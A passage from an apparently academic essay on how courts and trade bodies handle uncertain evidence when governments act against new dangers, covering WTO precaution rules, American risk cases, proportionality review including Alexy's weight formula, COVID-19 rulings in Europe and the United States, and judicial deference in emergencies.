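2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available, including information from international organisations and from other countries' measures.
3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

In that case, Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety of a fruit that their treatment killed the codling moth, an orchard pest. The Appellate Body ruled against Japan because, after adopting the rule, it had not looked for evidence on whether the varieties really differed and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable period. The length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to get, and here it would have been fairly easy.

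The Appellate Body read the first condition narrowly in *Japan – Apples* (2003), a dispute about a plant disease called fire blight. It held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Scientists had studied fire blight for about two centuries, so Japan could not use the exception merely because some uncertainty remained. A government facing a new disease would meet the condition much more easily.

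The WTO also bars measures based on hypothetical risk. Ferri recounts how the United States and Canada successfully challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In its 1998 ruling, the Appellate Body said that science can never guarantee that a substance is safe, and that the theoretical uncertainty this leaves was not the kind of risk that governments had to assess. The EU had not claimed that its ban was provisional, so it could not use Article 5.7 to excuse gaps in its evidence.

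### American law

American courts have not settled on one threshold, and the statutes they have interpreted differ in wording. The most permissive of the leading cases is *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, under a Clean Air Act provision that allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that this wording required proof of actual harm, which the EPA lacked because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. A majority of a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the manufacturers, but the full court reversed that result by five votes to four.

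Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned for the majority that endangering people means putting them at risk, which can happen before anybody is hurt. A lower probability of harm is enough to justify regulation when the possible harm is more severe. The EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and projections from imperfect evidence, but not on hunches or wild guesses. The case for acting early rests on similar reasoning. Congress approved of the result and in 1977 changed the statute to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

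The Supreme Court was stricter in the *Benzene* case of 1980, which involved a different agency and statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. Its evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers exposed to much higher levels. For lower levels, its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe. The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

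Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, said that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. A risk can be significant even if the harm itself is unlikely. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

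The test still causes trouble when scientists do not know whether a danger exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that low doses of a chemical kill one worker in 100, and a 70% chance that they are harmless. Averaged over both possibilities, a worker's chance of dying is 3 in 1,000, which is higher than Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. But the agency cannot show that the chemical is more likely than not to kill anyone at that dose. A court that required that proof would block the rule, while a court that followed *Ethyl* could weigh the 30% chance together with the number of possible deaths. The second approach is better suited to epistemic uncertainty. OSHA eventually produced the benzene estimates the Supreme Court wanted and adopted the same limit, 1 part per million, in 1987.

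### The asbestos emergency standard

OSHA can also impose a temporary emergency standard immediately, without first inviting public comment, if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is "necessary" to protect them. It then has six months to replace the temporary standard with a permanent one.

In November 1983 OSHA used this power to lower the limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually save about 80 lives. An industry group sued, and in *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984) a federal appeals court in New Orleans held the standard invalid. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found, for two main reasons, that OSHA had not justified using its emergency power.

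The court first questioned OSHA's estimate of the harm from six months of exposure, which the agency had calculated with a mathematical model from data on workers with long exposure. The judges thought such calculations too uncertain to support an emergency standard when they had not been open to public comment. They also doubted that the standard was necessary, since OSHA could have obtained much of the benefit by enforcing existing rules, such as those requiring employers to provide respirators.

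The point about enforcement is persuasive. If respirators would have saved many of the same workers, the new limit itself would have prevented fewer deaths than OSHA claimed. The objection to the estimate is harder to accept. Cancers caused by asbestos take decades to appear, so nobody could have observed the effect of a six-month change, and any estimate had to come from a model. A court that distrusts models will find it difficult to approve any emergency standard for a slow-acting carcinogen. The judges' question about why this was an emergency was more reasonable, because OSHA had known about asbestos for years and could have started the ordinary procedure earlier. OSHA completed that procedure in June 1986 and set the permanent limit at 0.2 fibres, stricter than the emergency standard the court had rejected.

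The European judges in the BSE case accepted weaker evidence because the matter was urgent. In the asbestos case, the judges were more demanding because the emergency procedure removed the stage at which outsiders could have found mistakes in the agency's figures. Both responses are reasonable, but they conflict when a government acts within a week, because it will have less evidence than usual and less time to let anyone check it.

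### Whether a new danger can meet the threshold in time

These thresholds already accommodate much of the argument for acting early. The EU and WTO rules and the *Ethyl* decision all allow a government to restrict a product while the science is incomplete. Even the *Benzene* opinion, which set the strictest test for ordinary rules, did not require OSHA to prove that a particular number of workers would die.

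The courts usually want some evidence specific to the danger. Ferri discusses a 2003 case about genetically modified food in which the Court of Justice asked for "specific evidence" from which officials could reasonably conclude that the restriction was necessary. The governments that won their cases could provide such evidence because scientists had been studying the danger, or something closely related to it, for years. The Commission had a decade of research on BSE as well as the ten patients. Lead was a known poison long before the EPA restricted it in petrol, and the dispute was about how much harm the lead from cars was doing.

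A new kind of danger may have no history, so the first specific evidence of it may be its victims. This happened in part with BSE. The scientists thought the ten patients had probably caught the disease before 1989, so the evidence that justified the 1996 export ban came at least seven years too late to protect them. If the Commission had imposed the same ban in 1990, when human infection was still what the judges later called a theoretical hypothesis, its defence would have been much weaker.

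Britain had nevertheless banned the riskiest offal from food in 1989, years before the ten cases came to light. This narrow, fairly cheap precaution shows that governments can sometimes take useful steps on evidence that would not justify closing an export market. A rule that made the required evidence depend on the severity of both the restriction and the danger would allow such steps. *Ethyl* supplies only the part about danger, by relating the required probability to the possible harm.

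Abolishing the bar on hypothetical risk would help with the rare new danger that turns out to be real, but it would also let a government restrict anything someone could tell a frightening story about. It is better to obtain specific evidence before anyone is hurt. Some of it can come from laboratory tests and animal experiments, and from requiring companies to test their products, as European pesticide law does. Similar dangers can also provide evidence. Scientists already knew that related brain diseases affected sheep and people, which gave them a reason to worry about BSE before there was a human case. None of these judgments settles whether such a resemblance would be enough by itself.

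The third and fourth conditions of Article 5.7 suggest another way to deal with weak evidence. A court could accept a slight but genuine indication of danger for the first weeks of a restriction, and expect more from the government at each renewal. Officials who had commissioned tests and were waiting for results could keep the measure for a while, but those who had made no effort to find out would lose it, even if the danger was still as uncertain as on the first day.

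## Proportionality: how courts weigh a measure when the facts are uncertain

A government may have enough evidence of danger to act and still choose a measure that is too harsh. Courts in Europe and many other places examine that choice with proportionality analysis. Judges often begin by asking whether the aim is legitimate, which is seldom in dispute in an emergency because hardly anyone denies that a government may protect lives. Three steps follow:

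1. Suitability: the measure can help to achieve its aim.
2. Necessity: no other measure would work at least as well and restrict the right less.
3. Balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense: the benefits outweigh the harm to the right.

The government normally has to prove all three, and a measure that fails any one of them is unlawful.

### How uncertainty defeats each step

Sánchez Barroso points out in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* that each step depends on facts about what the measure does. In a new emergency, those facts may be unknown. In early 2020, governments limited the number of people in a room while scientists still disagreed about whether the coronavirus spread through the air in tiny droplets. Authorities also stopped people who had had Covid-19 from donating blood, in case the virus spread through blood. Later research supported the room limits but apparently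 not the restriction on blood donation. No government could have proved that either measure was suitable when it acted.

A strict judge can make even this first step hard to pass. In *Verbot des Außer-Haus-Verkauf alkoholischer Getränke* (2020), the Bavarian court VG Bayreuth found a ban on takeaway alcohol unsuitable because neither selling alcohol nor drinking it leads directly to infections. That seems too demanding, because a ban may reduce infections indirectly if people with drinks tend to gather in a square.

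Necessity is harder to prove because it requires a comparison with a measure the government did not take. A ministry might be able to show that closing every restaurant reduced infections, but it would also have to show that halving the number of tables would have achieved less. Before COVID-19, no country had tried a general lockdown against a modern pandemic. Sánchez Barroso notes that researchers still dispute how much more lockdowns achieved than milder restrictions.

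In the balancing step, a measure's benefits and harms can both be unknown. More than 150 countries closed schools during the pandemic. Nobody knew how many infections this would prevent, and researchers were still studying the harm to children's education and mental health years later. In April 2020, a judge weighing the benefits of closing schools against the harm would have had no good figure for either.

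### Doubt counts in favour of the right

The traditional rule for cases in which such doubts remain is *in dubio pro libertate*, Latin for "in doubt, for liberty". Under this rule, the government loses if it cannot show that its measure is suitable, necessary and balanced.

In ordinary times this is a good rule. A ministry has staff, money and usually several years to find out whether a restriction will work, while the people it restricts have none of these. The restriction is also certain to affect them, so it seems fair to ask the ministry for good evidence that it will help.

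In an emergency, the rule can require evidence that arrives too late. Ondřejek and Horák illustrate this with a hijacked aircraft that may be heading for a city. If the authorities had to be nearly certain that the hijackers would crash it, they could shoot it down only seconds before impact. If a reasonable suspicion of hijacking were enough, they could shoot much earlier, but might kill passengers who would have regained control of the plane.

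The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a more gradual rule, known as the second law of balancing. The more serious the interference with a right, the more certain the government must be about the facts that justify it. Under this rule, a city could require people to keep two metres apart on fairly weak evidence but would need much better evidence to confine them to their homes.

### Alexy's weight formula

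Alexy also put the balancing step into a formula:

**Weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)**

In the upper line, I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, W₁ is the right's abstract weight (how important it is in general), and R₁ is how reliable the evidence of the interference is. The lower line has the same three quantities for the public interest. I₂ is the size of the benefit, W₂ is the abstract weight of the public interest, and R₂ is how reliable the evidence for the benefit is. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the court strikes down the measure. If it is below 1, the court upholds the measure.

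Alexy normally scores interferences and benefits as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). He scores the reliability of premises as 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. Suppose that a ban on outdoor events is a moderate and certain interference, that it may have a serious benefit for public health, and that the abstract weights are equal and so cancel out.

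| Reliability of the expected benefit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/4) | 2: the measure falls |
| 1/2 | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) | 1: a tie |
| 1 | (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1) | 0.5: the measure stands |

All three rows involve the same ban and the same possible benefit, and differ only in the quality of the evidence. Ties need a further rule. Alexy leaves them to the legislature, while a strict reading of *in dubio pro libertate* would decide them in favor of the right the ban restricts.

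The second law of balancing follows from the same arithmetic. When the benefit is serious, a light interference needs a reliability of only 1/4 to tie, a moderate one needs 1/2, and a serious one needs 1. A lockdown that counts as a serious interference can therefore do no better than tie on this scale, even if everyone is certain that it will work. If the evidence is in the lowest category, the result is 4, and the lockdown fails by a wide margin.

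Sánchez Barroso objects that the second law does not account for catastrophes of unknown size and probability. He argues that it would probably have ruled out the severe early Covid-19 measures, which he credits with saving many lives. A court could answer by extending the scale. If a possible catastrophe scored 64 instead of 4, the same lockdown would score 4 ÷ (64 × 1/4), or 0.25, and would easily stand. But the judge cannot use the formula to choose between 4 and 64, so the result would again depend on who predicts the bigger disaster.

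He suggests starting from the threat instead of the restriction. A government could act on unreliable information if the expected damage were grave and probable enough to make up for it. He thinks the first lockdowns in Italy and Spain would pass this test because catastrophic damage was highly probable if the assumptions behind them were correct. He leaves open how likely the assumptions themselves had to be, as the EU judges did in *Blaise*.

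Reliability is also different from probability. Scientists may have excellent evidence that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this winter. The formula has no separate place for the 5%, so a judge would have to account for it by counting the measure's benefit as smaller. The numbers are best treated as a way of showing which assumption decides the case, not as measurements.

### A ban on gatherings in Switzerland

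On 17 March 2020, Switzerland banned all public and private gatherings. Four days earlier, a milder order had let local authorities exempt political events, but the government removed that option. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban risked up to three years in prison. A trade-union association in Geneva, the Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS), had to cancel an event planned for 1 May. The government allowed gatherings of up to 30 people from 30 May and larger ones, including political gatherings, a week later.

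CGAS complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which in *Communauté genevoise d’action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022) found a violation of the freedom of assembly. A Chamber of seven judges reached this result by four votes to three. Despite the urgency, the majority found the ban disproportionate for several reasons:

- A complete ban needs strong reasons and especially thorough examination by the courts. No Swiss court had weighed this one while it was in force.
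- The government had not explained why hundreds of people could work together in a factory that took precautions when an outdoor event with similar precautions was illegal.
- The ban lasted two and a half months, and the penalties were severe enough to deter people from organising anything.

The majority did not blame the government for acting without a long parliamentary debate, but they thought the lack of one made independent judicial review "all the more vital".

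Ondřejek and Horák criticise the judgment for making hardly any allowance for how little anyone knew in the spring of 2020. They are right that the judges mentioned the uncertainty but gave it little weight. However, the court could ask Switzerland why it treated factories and demonstrations differently without demanding scientific certainty. Even without knowing how the virus spread, Switzerland could have argued that closing factories would do more economic damage, or that employers can keep workers apart more easily than the police can keep demonstrators apart. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, thought the essential message was that courts must be able to review such far-reaching bans, and stressed that the judgment did not stop governments from restricting rights in a pandemic.

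The judgment never became final because the case went to the court's Grand Chamber of seventeen judges. In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2023), the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible, with five judges dissenting. According to the court's notice, *Judgment concerning Switzerland* (2023), the association should first have gone to the Swiss courts, where it could have appealed against a decision applying the ban and challenged the ban's constitutionality. The original Chamber had thought this remedy useless in practice because Switzerland's highest court had not examined such complaints on their merits during the lockdown.

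The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the ban was proportionate, so the 2022 judgment is a useful example of how judges reason about a total ban, but not a precedent.

### Two German cases

The coronavirus spread through several German meat plants in the spring of 2020. In July, the state of Baden-Württemberg issued the *Corona-Verordnung Schlachtbetriebe und Fleischverarbeitung* (2020), which required large plants to test their workers twice a week. According to a summary by QS (2020), a German food-quality scheme, the requirement applied to plants with more than 100 employees in slaughtering and cutting. Workers who could show they had antibodies were exempt.

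On 30 July, the state's highest administrative court, in Mannheim, ruled that the order was disproportionate. Ondřejek and Horák report that the main reason was that milder alternatives existed. The state could have exempted workers who had little contact with colleagues, or required tests only for a particular reason, such as a worker's return from holiday. Nine days later the ministries issued an amendment, *Änderung der Corona-Verordnung Schlachtbetriebe und Fleischverarbeitung* (2020), which reduced the tests to one a week and allowed exemptions on request.

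The ruling shows how easily a court can overlook half of the necessity test, which requires an alternative to be both milder and equally effective. The alternatives here were certainly milder, but testing only people back from holiday would miss anyone who caught the virus at home or on the production line, and in July 2020 nobody could say how many that would be. An exemption for workers with few contacts is easier to defend. A Bavarian court was more lenient with a narrower measure. In VG Augsburg's *Untersuchung auf Verdacht von SARS-CoV-2* (2020), it found an order to test the workers at a single meat plant proportionate and refused to suspend it.

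The other case concerned a Bavarian rule that, from June 2020, allowed groups of up to ten people to meet in public but banned "partying and barbecuing" in public places, however few people took part. A man who wanted to use the official barbecue sites by the river Isar in Munich asked the court to suspend the barbecue ban. The government replied that the sites attracted crowds in summer, that distances between groups would be hard to enforce, and that people could easily do without barbecues.

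In VGH München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen infektionsschutzrechtliches Verbot, auf öffentlichen Plätzen und Anlagen zu grillen* (2020), Bavaria's highest administrative court provisionally suspended a statewide infection-control ban on grilling in public squares and parks. The court accepted that the ban was suitable, because closing popular sites would help to prevent crowds, but found that it was not necessary. Both sides agreed that grilling is harmless in itself and that the danger came from crowds, which formed mainly in big cities. The statewide ban also covered places without such crowds, and local orders would have been less restrictive. The court also found unequal treatment, partly because a comparable picnic was legal. It ruled on 1 September, the day before the order was due to expire. The ban on partying was not part of the case and remained in force.

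Ondřejek and Horák present the Swiss case and both German ones as products of *in dubio pro libertate*. This fits the slaughterhouse case best. In the barbecue case, the deciding facts were where crowds formed and what risks Bavaria already accepted, and officials could have established both without knowing much about the virus. A clearer example of doubt counting against the government came that November in VGH München's *Wöchentliche Corona-Testpflicht für Grenzgänger* (2020). The court thought weekly tests for people who crossed the border from Austria to work were probably disproportionate, partly because their benefit was doubtful on the knowledge then available.

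### Precautionary review

Ondřejek and Horák want to keep the three steps but have doubt count in favour of the measure instead of against it. Under their proposal, which may be called precautionary review, courts would strike down an emergency measure only if it is manifestly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate. "Manifestly" means that the available evidence makes it very likely that the measure fails that step.

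At the suitability step, a court would uphold the measure unless it very likely could not contribute to the aim at all. Few measures would fail this test early in a pandemic. A ban on online protests, for example, would fail because online protests cannot spread a virus.

At the necessity step, a measure would fail only if a milder alternative was very likely to be at least as effective. To defeat the barbecue ban, for example, the challenger would have to show that letting people barbecue three metres apart would very probably have prevented as many infections. Suppose the chance of that was 60% on the available evidence. The government would lose under ordinary review, because it could not rule out the alternative, but would win under precautionary review, because 60% is not "very likely". If later studies raised the figure to 95%, the ban would fail under both kinds of review.

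In the authors' view, an emergency affects the balancing step mainly by changing how reliable the expected benefit is. It does not alter the abstract weights or make it harder to see how much a ban restricts people. In the first row of the table, where that reliability is 1/4, the formula gives 2 and the measure fails. A court applying precautionary review would uphold the same measure, because nobody could yet show that the harm very likely exceeded the benefit. If research then established that the benefit was only light, the calculation would be (2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 1). The result would again be 2, but the court would now have good evidence for it and would strike the measure down.

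The theory is based on the assumption that the harm to rights is fairly certain, which is true of a banned demonstration. It fits school closures less well because their harm to children was also uncertain. If a court resolves doubts about the benefit in the government's favour and then ignores unproven harms, the government gains twice from the same lack of research. It would be fairer to treat serious, plausible harms from the measure with the same caution as those from the virus.

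Precautionary review becomes stricter over time. As scientists learn more, it gets easier to show that a restriction is pointless or that a milder one would work, so a ban that was lawful in March may be unlawful by September. The standard also varies with how serious and uncertain the situation is. This flexibility is sensible, but a minister cannot predict when courts will require more than that a measure be "not manifestly unnecessary".

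### Who has to prove what

Ondřejek and Horák say that under precautionary review, the opponents of a measure bear the consequences of uncertainty instead of the government. They do not specify what each side must then argue and prove at each step, or to what standard.

Sánchez Barroso is not convinced that the burden of proof should shift to people whose rights the government has restricted. It would be almost impossible for them to prove that a measure is disproportionate when the government adopted it precisely because nobody knew enough. He also cites decisions by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and France's Council of State holding that factual uncertainty should not count against the people affected. One of the French decisions was about the suspension of visas during the pandemic.

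A possible compromise is to separate two duties that lawyers often combine under "burden of proof". Courts could require the government to produce its data, the advice it received, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them. The challenger would lose only if real doubt remained after that. Without the duty to produce, a government could win by withholding this evidence. A trade union, for example, cannot run an epidemiological study, but if it can see the advice, it can point out that the ministry's own advisers recommended a milder rule.

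Courts also have to decide whether to judge a measure by what was known when the government acted or by what is known at the time of the judgment. If judges consider only what the government knew when it acted, a measure may remain in force after scientists have shown it to be useless. Sánchez Barroso therefore prefers the knowledge available at the time of the judgment. This is right when a court decides whether a restriction may continue, but less fair when it decides, two years later, whether officials acted lawfully in the first week. A court can answer these questions separately, for example by finding that a ban was lawful in March but should have ended in June.

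### Weighing precaution separately

The legal scholar Klaus Meßerschmidt proposed a different approach in 2020. Ondřejek and Horák quote him as holding that the precautionary principle has no general precedence over proportionality but "may prevail against the proportionality test". They take this to mean that a court would first apply the ordinary test, then ask whether the need for precaution justifies upholding a measure that failed it.

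They think this is more dangerous than adjusting the steps in advance, because judges would get into the habit of overriding results they found too strict. But Meßerschmidt's version has an advantage. If a court says that a lockdown failed the ordinary test and survived only because of the emergency, everyone knows that it should be reviewed again soon, whereas in precautionary review the same lockdown simply passes. A court using Meßerschmidt's approach would still have to say when precaution prevails, though, and any good answer would probably refer to the same things: how serious the threat is, how little people know, and how much the measure restricts them. With the adjusted steps, a judge at least has to consider these in relation to a particular alternative or harm.

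Sánchez Barroso considers a third possibility, in which lawmakers decide beforehand which information courts should use when experts cannot settle a question. Early in the pandemic, nobody knew whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Restrictions on healthy-looking people were clearly proportionate if a court assumed the worst, but not if it assumed the best. A rule would at least treat similar dangers alike, and an elected legislature would have chosen it. But a rule that always assumed the worst would ignore probability, as maximin does.

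### Additional checks

Since proportionality analysis cannot be the only control when the facts are unknown, Sánchez Barroso would add checks that do not depend on knowing them. Before restricting a right, a government would have to complete three tasks:

- Say exactly what harm it wants to prevent. "Protecting public health" would be too vague.
- Get an expert assessment of the threat, including the side effects of both acting and not acting.
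- Respond to that assessment openly, so that a court can check whether officials understood it and whether their decision is consistent with it.

Judges can check all this without expertise in epidemiology. In July 2020, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled several pandemic restrictions because the official file contained no express justification for them. But an elaborate file takes time to prepare, and a skilful ministry can write good reasons for a bad measure. In the first days of an emergency, a court might reasonably accept a two-page justification and expect a proper assessment a few weeks later.

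His second addition is a principle of temporariness, separate from proportionality. Courts often consider a restriction milder if it is short, and he thinks this can mislead them. A rule that keeps a chaplain from a dying patient may apply for only ten minutes, but for that patient the loss is total. The principle would require governments to justify how long a restriction lasts, update their data at fixed intervals and evaluate the results afterwards.

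### A government that produces no new data

Precautionary review depends on a steady supply of evidence. Ondřejek and Horák assume that knowledge will improve as an emergency continues. It did in the pandemic, because thousands of researchers around the world were studying the same virus and no single government could have stopped them.

Suppose instead that a government closes a region around a chemical plant after a suspected leak, controls access to the site and never publishes a measurement. A year later, outsiders know no more than they did on the first day. On a literal reading of the proposal, the closure is still not manifestly unnecessary, and the residents lose again. The government can therefore prolong lenient review by finding out less. This can happen even if ministers are honest, because an official who fears an embarrassing result has a good reason not to commission the study.

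The proposal therefore needs a duty to investigate, such as Sánchez Barroso's requirement to update the data. Courts could enforce it by distinguishing doubts that nobody could have resolved from doubts that the government did not try to resolve. If a small team could have taken soil samples in a week, then after two months the missing results should count against the closure. World trade law already attaches a similar duty to provisional measures.

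### Ordinary policy presented as crisis response

The lenient standard also gives governments a reason to describe ordinary policies as emergency measures. Ondřejek and Horák anticipate this and would limit precautionary review to measures meant to mitigate or avert the crisis, with the government having to prove that its measure qualifies. Anything else adopted during an emergency would get ordinary review, in which courts resolve doubt in favor of the right.

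It is unclear what this proof requires. Suppose a city has wanted for years to remove street traders because they block traffic, and when an epidemic begins, it bans them to prevent infections. The ban may really reduce crowding. If the city only has to show that this is plausible, it will pass easily and then receive lenient review at all three steps. If it has to prove that the ban will reduce infections, the court is demanding a certainty that precautionary review was meant not to require, and many genuine measures would fail too.

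Judges can learn more from facts that a government knows from the first day. They can check whether health officials asked for the ban, whether the city left equally crowded indoor markets open, and whether the ban ends when the epidemic does. None of these facts is conclusive, since an old plan may be useful in a new crisis. But a city that permanently closes the street stalls and leaves the indoor market open will struggle to explain how this responds to the virus. The Chamber in the Swiss case wanted the same kind of explanation when it asked about the factories.

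A measure can fail this inquiry even if the government acted in good faith. Sánchez Barroso discusses the smoking bans that India and South Africa introduced early in the pandemic. Smoking was harmful long before Covid-19, and the bans may have improved people's health. But they had a weak basis as a response to the virus, because the extra danger was greatest for long-term smokers, and a temporary ban could not undo years of smoking. A government that wants to reduce smoking can defend that policy under the ordinary test without relying on the emergency, because the evidence for it is strong.

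## Deference: when judges accept the government's assessment

Two courts could apply the same three steps to the same lockdown and reach opposite results if one checked the government's figures and the other accepted them. A court defers when it accepts the government's assessment in place of its own. Precautionary review builds deference into the steps, but most courts decide case by case how far to defer, and often do not explain why.

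Rytter, in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, starts from the principle that courts may review what governments do, so anyone who wants judges to defer has to justify that deference. Rytter finds four possible grounds for it in an emergency: the stakes are high, the government has to act quickly, protecting the population is its first responsibility, and it has the experts. All four have some force, but less than governments tend to claim.

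### Testing the reasons

Courts have good reason to defer to a health ministry on how a virus spreads, because the ministry employs epidemiologists and courts do not. But this reason applies only to judgments that experts have made. Vyhnánek, Blechová and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Proportionality*, describe a case in which the Israeli government defended limits on demonstrations while admitting that it had no data on infections at them, so a court that deferred would have been accepting a guess. Epidemiologists also have no special insight into how much a demonstration is worth.

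The need to act quickly explains why ministers may act before studying a problem properly. It is a weaker reason for judges to accept the government's assessment, because they often hear the case months later, when ministers have had time to collect evidence.

The democratic argument for deference is that voters can remove a minister but not a judge, so ministers should make the hard choices. Vyhnánek and colleagues point out that this argument applies to judicial review of rights in general and is no stronger in an emergency. Elections also do little to protect people who cannot vote, such as foreigners, and are less effective if the government has banned protests.

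The last reason is the harm a judicial mistake could do. If a hurried court wrongly blocks a health measure, many people could die. As in the invented example of a month-long restriction, that mistake may be far worse than allowing a needless measure. But a similar comparison can be made in almost every serious emergency, so a judge who relied on it alone would hardly ever rule against a government. A court can also reduce the harm from a mistaken ruling by delaying its effect by a month, or by blocking one rule and leaving officials free to write a better one.

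### Two lenient tests

American courts use rational-basis review for laws that do not affect a fundamental right or single people out by race or a similar characteristic. The law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Judges can supply the reason themselves, and the government does not have to prove it with evidence. If a city closed its parks in an epidemic, the closure would pass because crowds might gather there, even if nobody had checked whether the disease spread outdoors. Judges who apply this test do not examine whether the law works, whether a milder one would do, or what the lawmakers' real motive was.

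The English equivalent takes its name from a 1947 case about a cinema in Wednesbury. The local authority let the cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15. The Court of Appeal refused to interfere, saying that judges could do so only if officials had considered irrelevant matters, ignored relevant ones, or reached a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it.

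Wednesbury review is the more thorough of the two in one respect, because judges look at what officials actually considered. But they do not ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well, or weigh the benefits against the harm. Officials who rejected a milder option for a poor but not absurd reason would still win. English courts therefore normally use proportionality instead in cases about rights under the Human Rights Act 1998.

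### From Jacobson to the pandemic

In 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for all residents who had not had a successful one in the previous five years. Henning Jacobson refused. At his trial he offered evidence, mostly medical opinion against vaccination, but the judge excluded all of it as immaterial, and the court fined him five dollars.

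In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a compulsory smallpox vaccination law. It held that the legislature, not the courts, should decide "in the first instance" whether vaccination was the best way to prevent smallpox. Courts could still intervene if officials used the power in an arbitrary and oppressive manner. The Court deferred almost completely on the science, but doctors had been vaccinating people against smallpox for a century. The case is therefore a weak precedent for deferring to a government that faces a new disease with an untested measure.

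American judges relied on *Jacobson* anyway in 2020. That May, California limited religious services to a quarter of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. In *S. Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to suspend the limit. Chief Justice John Roberts, explaining only his own vote, cited *Jacobson* and wrote that officials need especially broad latitude where the science is uncertain. He thought unelected judges should not second-guess officials who stay within that latitude.

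Roberts also compared church services with concerts and lectures, which faced similar or stricter limits. He distinguished services from shops and banks, where people do not sit close together for long. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared services with restaurants, offices and supermarkets, which had no such cap. Both justices asked whether California had treated comparable activities alike, but the answer depended partly on how the virus spread.

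In November, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked much harsher limits. New York had restricted services to 10 people in its "red" zones and 25 in its "orange" ones, even in churches that could seat more than 1,000, while a large shop nearby could admit hundreds. The majority acknowledged that they were not public health experts, but found no evidence that the churches and synagogues in the case had spread the virus, and thought the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that Roberts's reason for deference, the newness of the disease, no longer applied.

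The court seems to have become stricter because its membership changed, rather than because scientists had learned more. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the decision was five to four, with the newly appointed Justice Amy Coney Barrett in the majority. Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts in May. The other four justices in the majority had already wanted to help the Californian church, so no justice changed sides.

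In February 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to California's rules in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Justice Samuel Alito proposed leaving the state's percentage caps in place for 30 days, then lifting them unless the state clearly showed that nothing milder would reduce infections as much. This is a sensible compromise, much like expecting more evidence each time a measure is renewed.

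### England and Germany

English judges deferred more. In December 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge to the country's first lockdown by Simon Dolan, a businessman. The court examined in detail whether the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 allowed ministers to impose a lockdown by regulation, and held that it did. It refused a full hearing on the claims that the lockdown was irrational and violated human rights, partly because ministers had already repealed the rules. The judges regarded choosing between competing harms as a political decision for a government that answers to Parliament. They therefore never tested the evidence for the lockdown, and their ruling is of little use in judging whether it was justified.

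Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the evidence more closely. From April 2021, a law known as the "federal emergency brake" imposed a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings in any district where the weekly number of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. In November 2021 the court upheld both measures after a full proportionality analysis that drew on written opinions from scientific bodies. Where the science was unsettled, it asked only whether parliament's assessment was tenable. It accepted, for example, that a curfew could reduce evening gatherings in people's homes, although experts disagreed about how well curfews worked.

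A government can still lose under this standard. In 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against a Bavarian lockdown rule from the start of the pandemic that banned people from leaving home merely to spend time outdoors. Vyhnánek and colleagues report that the judges allowed the state a margin for uncertainty and accepted that its infection figures were worse than the rest of the country's. But the judges found that Bavaria had not plausibly shown that the ban would do much to reduce contact between households.

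### Where judges should hold back

Rytter argues that judges should defer more on how serious a threat is than on the measures against it, more on facts than on questions of value and principle, such as equal treatment, and more on the substance of a decision than on the procedure that led to it.

A British case from 2004 illustrates the difference between the threat and the measure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government declared an emergency and indefinitely detained foreign terrorist suspects whom it could not deport. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted the declaration, although several of the judges were sceptical and one rejected it. The senior judge, Lord Bingham, thought ministers had to predict what terrorists might do and were entitled to err on the side of safety.

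But the court found the detention incompatible with human rights, because British suspects could be just as dangerous and the government did not lock them up. The judges could reach this conclusion without estimating the threat. If the police could watch British suspects without imprisoning them, ministers had to explain why the police could not do the same with foreigners.

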